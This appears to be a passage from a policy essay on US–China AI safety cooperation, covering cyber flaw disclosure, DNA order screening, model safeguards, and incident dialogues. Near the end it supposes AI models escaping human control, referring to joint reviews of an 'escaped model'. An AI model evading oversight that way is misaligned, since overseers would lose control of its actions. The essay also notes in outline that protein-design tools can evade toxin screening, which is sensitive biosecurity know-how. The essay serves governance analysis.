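| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions, bias, systems nobody can explain, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Outside audits, licensing or registration, watermarks, model evaluations, adversarial testing |
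| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, controls on AI's inputs, liability, pilot projects |

The study's results match the five questions on which topic is hardest. Overlap was weak on controlling AI's inputs, which would include a limit on compute. Overlap was moderate on evaluations and dangerous capabilities, and within dangerous capabilities Siddiqui and colleagues found "quite strong" overlap on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

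The top items on the two lists have little in common. The strongest shared concerns are about ordinary products, such as whether a system works reliably and whether users know what they are dealing with. These would be easy to separate from the rivalry, but each country can largely handle them at home. Human control of nuclear weapons is missing from the study's list, partly because Biden and Xi made their statement on it seven months after the researchers collected the documents.

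The lists differ because the two countries can share a concern that is hard to separate from their rivalry. Documents from both countries, for example, stress the need to prevent the theft of model weights, but each government may fear theft by the other. To avoid this problem, Siddiqui and colleagues suggest talks about criminals and other non-state groups with strong hacking skills. The two countries can also name the same risk but mean different things by it. In 2024 a Chinese state-linked test of AI models classed hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography, while US officials were asking how much a model would help someone build a weapon.

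The study is also dated. About 85% of the US passages came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. The Chinese standards committee TC260 mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in one draft of a 2024 standard but removed the mention from a later draft. By September 2025, the committee's safety framework listed the loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that AI applications for designing pathogens fall into the framework's "major" or "especially major" risk levels.

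Chinese officials' attention to AI risks is still uneven. The newsletter AI Safety in China noted that the government's arms control white paper mentioned the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals, but not biological or cyber misuse.

In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, former US diplomat Jay Kimmel reports a poll of seven former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China and six people involved in unofficial dialogues on AI safety. They rated twelve topics for cooperation by feasibility and value. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials saw a better than even chance of progress on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The topics that scored highest on feasibility and value combined were chemical, biological and nuclear threats; biosecurity controls on models; non-state actors; and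 nuclear risk.

These results fit the table fairly well, but the sample is small, with only thirteen people from one diplomat's network. Kimmel also took some of the topics from Siddiqui and colleagues, so the poll does not independently confirm that they had found the right ones. The most useful result may be that the people who had held talks with Chinese officials expected less of nearly every topic than the others did.

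### Cyber: a shared danger and a wanted weapon

Both countries carry out cyberattacks and have reason to fear AI-enabled ones. In the DigiChina forum on the May 2026 summit, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society said Chinese officials first dismissed Anthropic's Mythos as hype, then began to worry that US companies would keep such models from China while Chinese telecom networks and logistics systems stayed exposed. Lee thinks this gives Beijing a real incentive to support rules on misuse, escalation and crisis communication. It also gives Beijing an incentive to build a comparable model.

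The US government has the same divided interest, sometimes within one agency. The National Security Agency (NSA) both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones. Under the executive order of June 2026, security agencies are to set a benchmark for dangerous cyber abilities, and developers may give them up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Asia Society reports that the benchmark will be secret, because publishing it could reveal what US cyber forces can do. That secrecy would make it hard for Washington to agree on a common threshold with Beijing.

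Repairing software is easier to separate than limiting attacks, at least when both countries use the same software. Suppose a government finds a flaw in a widely used program. Kept secret, the flaw is worth 3 as a weapon, but if someone else finds it and attacks first, the government loses 10. Reporting the flaw so that the program's developers can fix it removes both the weapon and the danger. If the chance that someone else will find and use it is 10%, the expected loss is only 1, and the government does better to keep the secret. If AI models become so good at finding flaws that the chance rises to 50%, the expected loss is 5 and reporting is better. The balance tips at 30%. (The numbers are invented.)

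The spread of capable models could make fixing software flaws more attractive to both governments, even without an agreement. This may help explain why the former officials in Kimmel's poll were relatively hopeful about open-source software, which runs in both countries. The same reasoning doesn't apply to software that only the rival uses, because leaving its flaws unfixed doesn't put a government's own country at risk. A government that expects others to find a secret flaw soon may also decide to exploit it while it can.

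Limits on attacks have a discouraging precedent. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because it depended on a government's intent and neither side trusted the other to judge that. Xiao proposes, more concretely, that the two countries identify protected kinds of infrastructure and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled attacks.

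Hospitals are a more realistic start than power grids for a list of protected targets, because both armed forces may want access to power grids and ports in case of war. Recent revelations about Chinese operations against US infrastructure make the subject especially sensitive, according to Asia Society. A list that protected hospitals would also avoid the argument over intent, because attacking a hospital is forbidden whatever the reason, but someone would still have to establish who attacked.

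Before the September talks, Washington floated asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked attacks, according to *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. A US company that caught a ransomware gang using its model could warn a Chinese company to look for the same gang. This works for criminals, whom neither government wants to protect, but it would not work for hackers employed by either state, because the companies could hardly expose them without getting into trouble at home.

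In the DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo went further, suggesting that Washington at least consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of models like Mythos. Chinese engineers could then use the models to find flaws in their own networks, but also in American ones, so this help is much harder to separate from the rivalry than sharing repairs.

### Biology: screening DNA or restraining models

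Biological misuse is a better candidate because neither government would gain from a terrorist's epidemic, which could reach both countries within weeks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international group of experts who warned that as AI gets better at tasks such as designing pathogens, misuse requires less expertise. But someone who wants to make a dangerous virus needs its genetic material as well as instructions, and people without a sample can order pieces of it from companies that make custom DNA.

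Those companies can screen their orders. Software compares each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and staff check who the customer is before filling a suspicious order. Screening works the same way whether the customer got advice from Claude, GLM-5.3 or a textbook. It doesn't restrict AI or require AI chips.

The list of dangerous sequences and customers' orders are both sensitive, but encryption can protect them. SecureDNA, a free screening system designed by researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, checks orders against the list without revealing either.

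The United States and China each benefit from screening their own companies' orders for synthetic DNA, but each remains exposed if a buyer can go to a company abroad that does not screen. Australia faced this problem with chemical exporters in 1985. Both governments would therefore gain from a common minimum standard, which should also cover the machines that let laboratories make their own DNA.

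Progress in AI affects how well screening works. In 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that protein-design tools could rewrite known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After updates, the software caught most of the rewritten toxins. The two countries would have to keep exchanging such updates, but a description of what the software misses is useful to an attacker until everyone has installed the fix.

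Safeguards in the models are harder to separate from the rivalry. A company that sells access to a closed model can block dangerous biology questions, but the developer of an open-weight model would have to leave the dangerous material out of training or not publish the weights. Leaving it out may make the model worse at medical research, and the two countries also compete in biotechnology.

A limit on specialised biology models would come closer still to the contested technology. Biden's 2023 order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if training used more than 10²³ operations, compared with 10²⁶ for general models. Reporting is much milder than a ban, but if China and the United States adopted such a threshold together, each would need some way to check the other's training runs. That would be harder at the biological threshold, which is a thousand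 times lower, because smaller runs need fewer chips and are easier to hide.

The US approach to nuclear risks from AI is one way to build safeguards without sharing the underlying secrets. Since April 2024, US nuclear weapons laboratories have tested Anthropic's models on classified computers. Asia Society reports that government and company experts then developed a classifier that detects dangerous nuclear questions, and that Anthropic is sharing the method with other US developers through an industry group. A Chinese laboratory could work with Chinese companies to test their models and develop a similar classifier for biology. The two governments could then compare how they build and test classifiers without revealing the dangerous questions and answers.

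Asia Society says chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be the most tractable subject for early technical exchange, since neither country wants third parties to gain such capabilities. The former officials in Kimmel's poll were less confident that governments could make progress on these risks. Part of the reason may be that each country has accused the other of dangerous biological research, and the Biological Weapons Convention gives neither a way to check. Screening DNA orders would be a sensible place to begin because it does not require settling those accusations.

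### Whether small agreements lead to larger ones

The measures easiest to separate from the rivalry do little to reduce the risk of losing control of a very capable model. Whether they are still worth pursuing depends partly on how they affect the chance of broader cooperation.

Suppose a limit on frontier training would be worth 100 and an incident channel is worth 2. Agreeing on the channel would do more harm than good if it lowered the chance of the limit by more than two percentage points, and would be worth 4 instead of 2 if it raised that chance by two points. People who think a limit would be extremely valuable should care more about this side effect than about the channel itself.

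Kimmel expects information sharing to lay the groundwork for more ambitious arrangements, but also describes how it could replace them. Both governments may want to talk without acting, because talks give them something to announce after a difficult summit, make them look responsible and delay binding rules. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes putting the pace of AI development on the agenda from the start, which would reduce that risk. But neither government wanted to discuss a slowdown in September, and insisting on it might have left them without a channel for talks as well.

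In *AI Dialogue with China*, the conservative-leaning R Street Institute supports crisis channels and talks on shared concerns, but warns that they could drift towards enforceable limits on US companies. It points out that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began as talks. These are poor examples of drift, because the United States called the 1921 naval conference to limit fleets, and Nixon gave up US biological weapons in 1969, before negotiators agreed on the convention.

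The US–Soviet hotline agreement of June 1963 is a mixed precedent. It came less than two months before the test ban. According to Lawfare, leaders later used the hotline to try to calm crises such as the Six-Day War of 1967. But the Cuban Missile Crisis led to both agreements, so the hotline may not have helped bring about the test ban.

The US and Chinese armed forces began regular meetings on safety at sea in 1998 under a small agreement. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, treat these meetings as a model for AI because they are regular, narrow in scope and useful to both sides. China cancelled them in 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and later resumed them. The meetings have not led to a limit on either navy in 28 years, although nothing suggests that they prevented one.

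A small agreement is more likely to help if it produces something a larger one would need. Another declaration that humans should control AI would produce very little. Godek and Elmgren want a standing dialogue that would define AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set procedures for alerts and review incidents afterwards. The reviews may be the most valuable part, because two governments that had examined the same escaped model together would find it harder to disagree about how dangerous it was. Both governments would need technical staff for these reviews. Asia Society attributes the end of the Geneva talks mainly to a lack of institutions with both technical knowledge and authority, and neither country has fully built such institutions since. CAISI, the US body, can test models but cannot stop a release, and its Chinese counterpart, CnAISDA, does neither.
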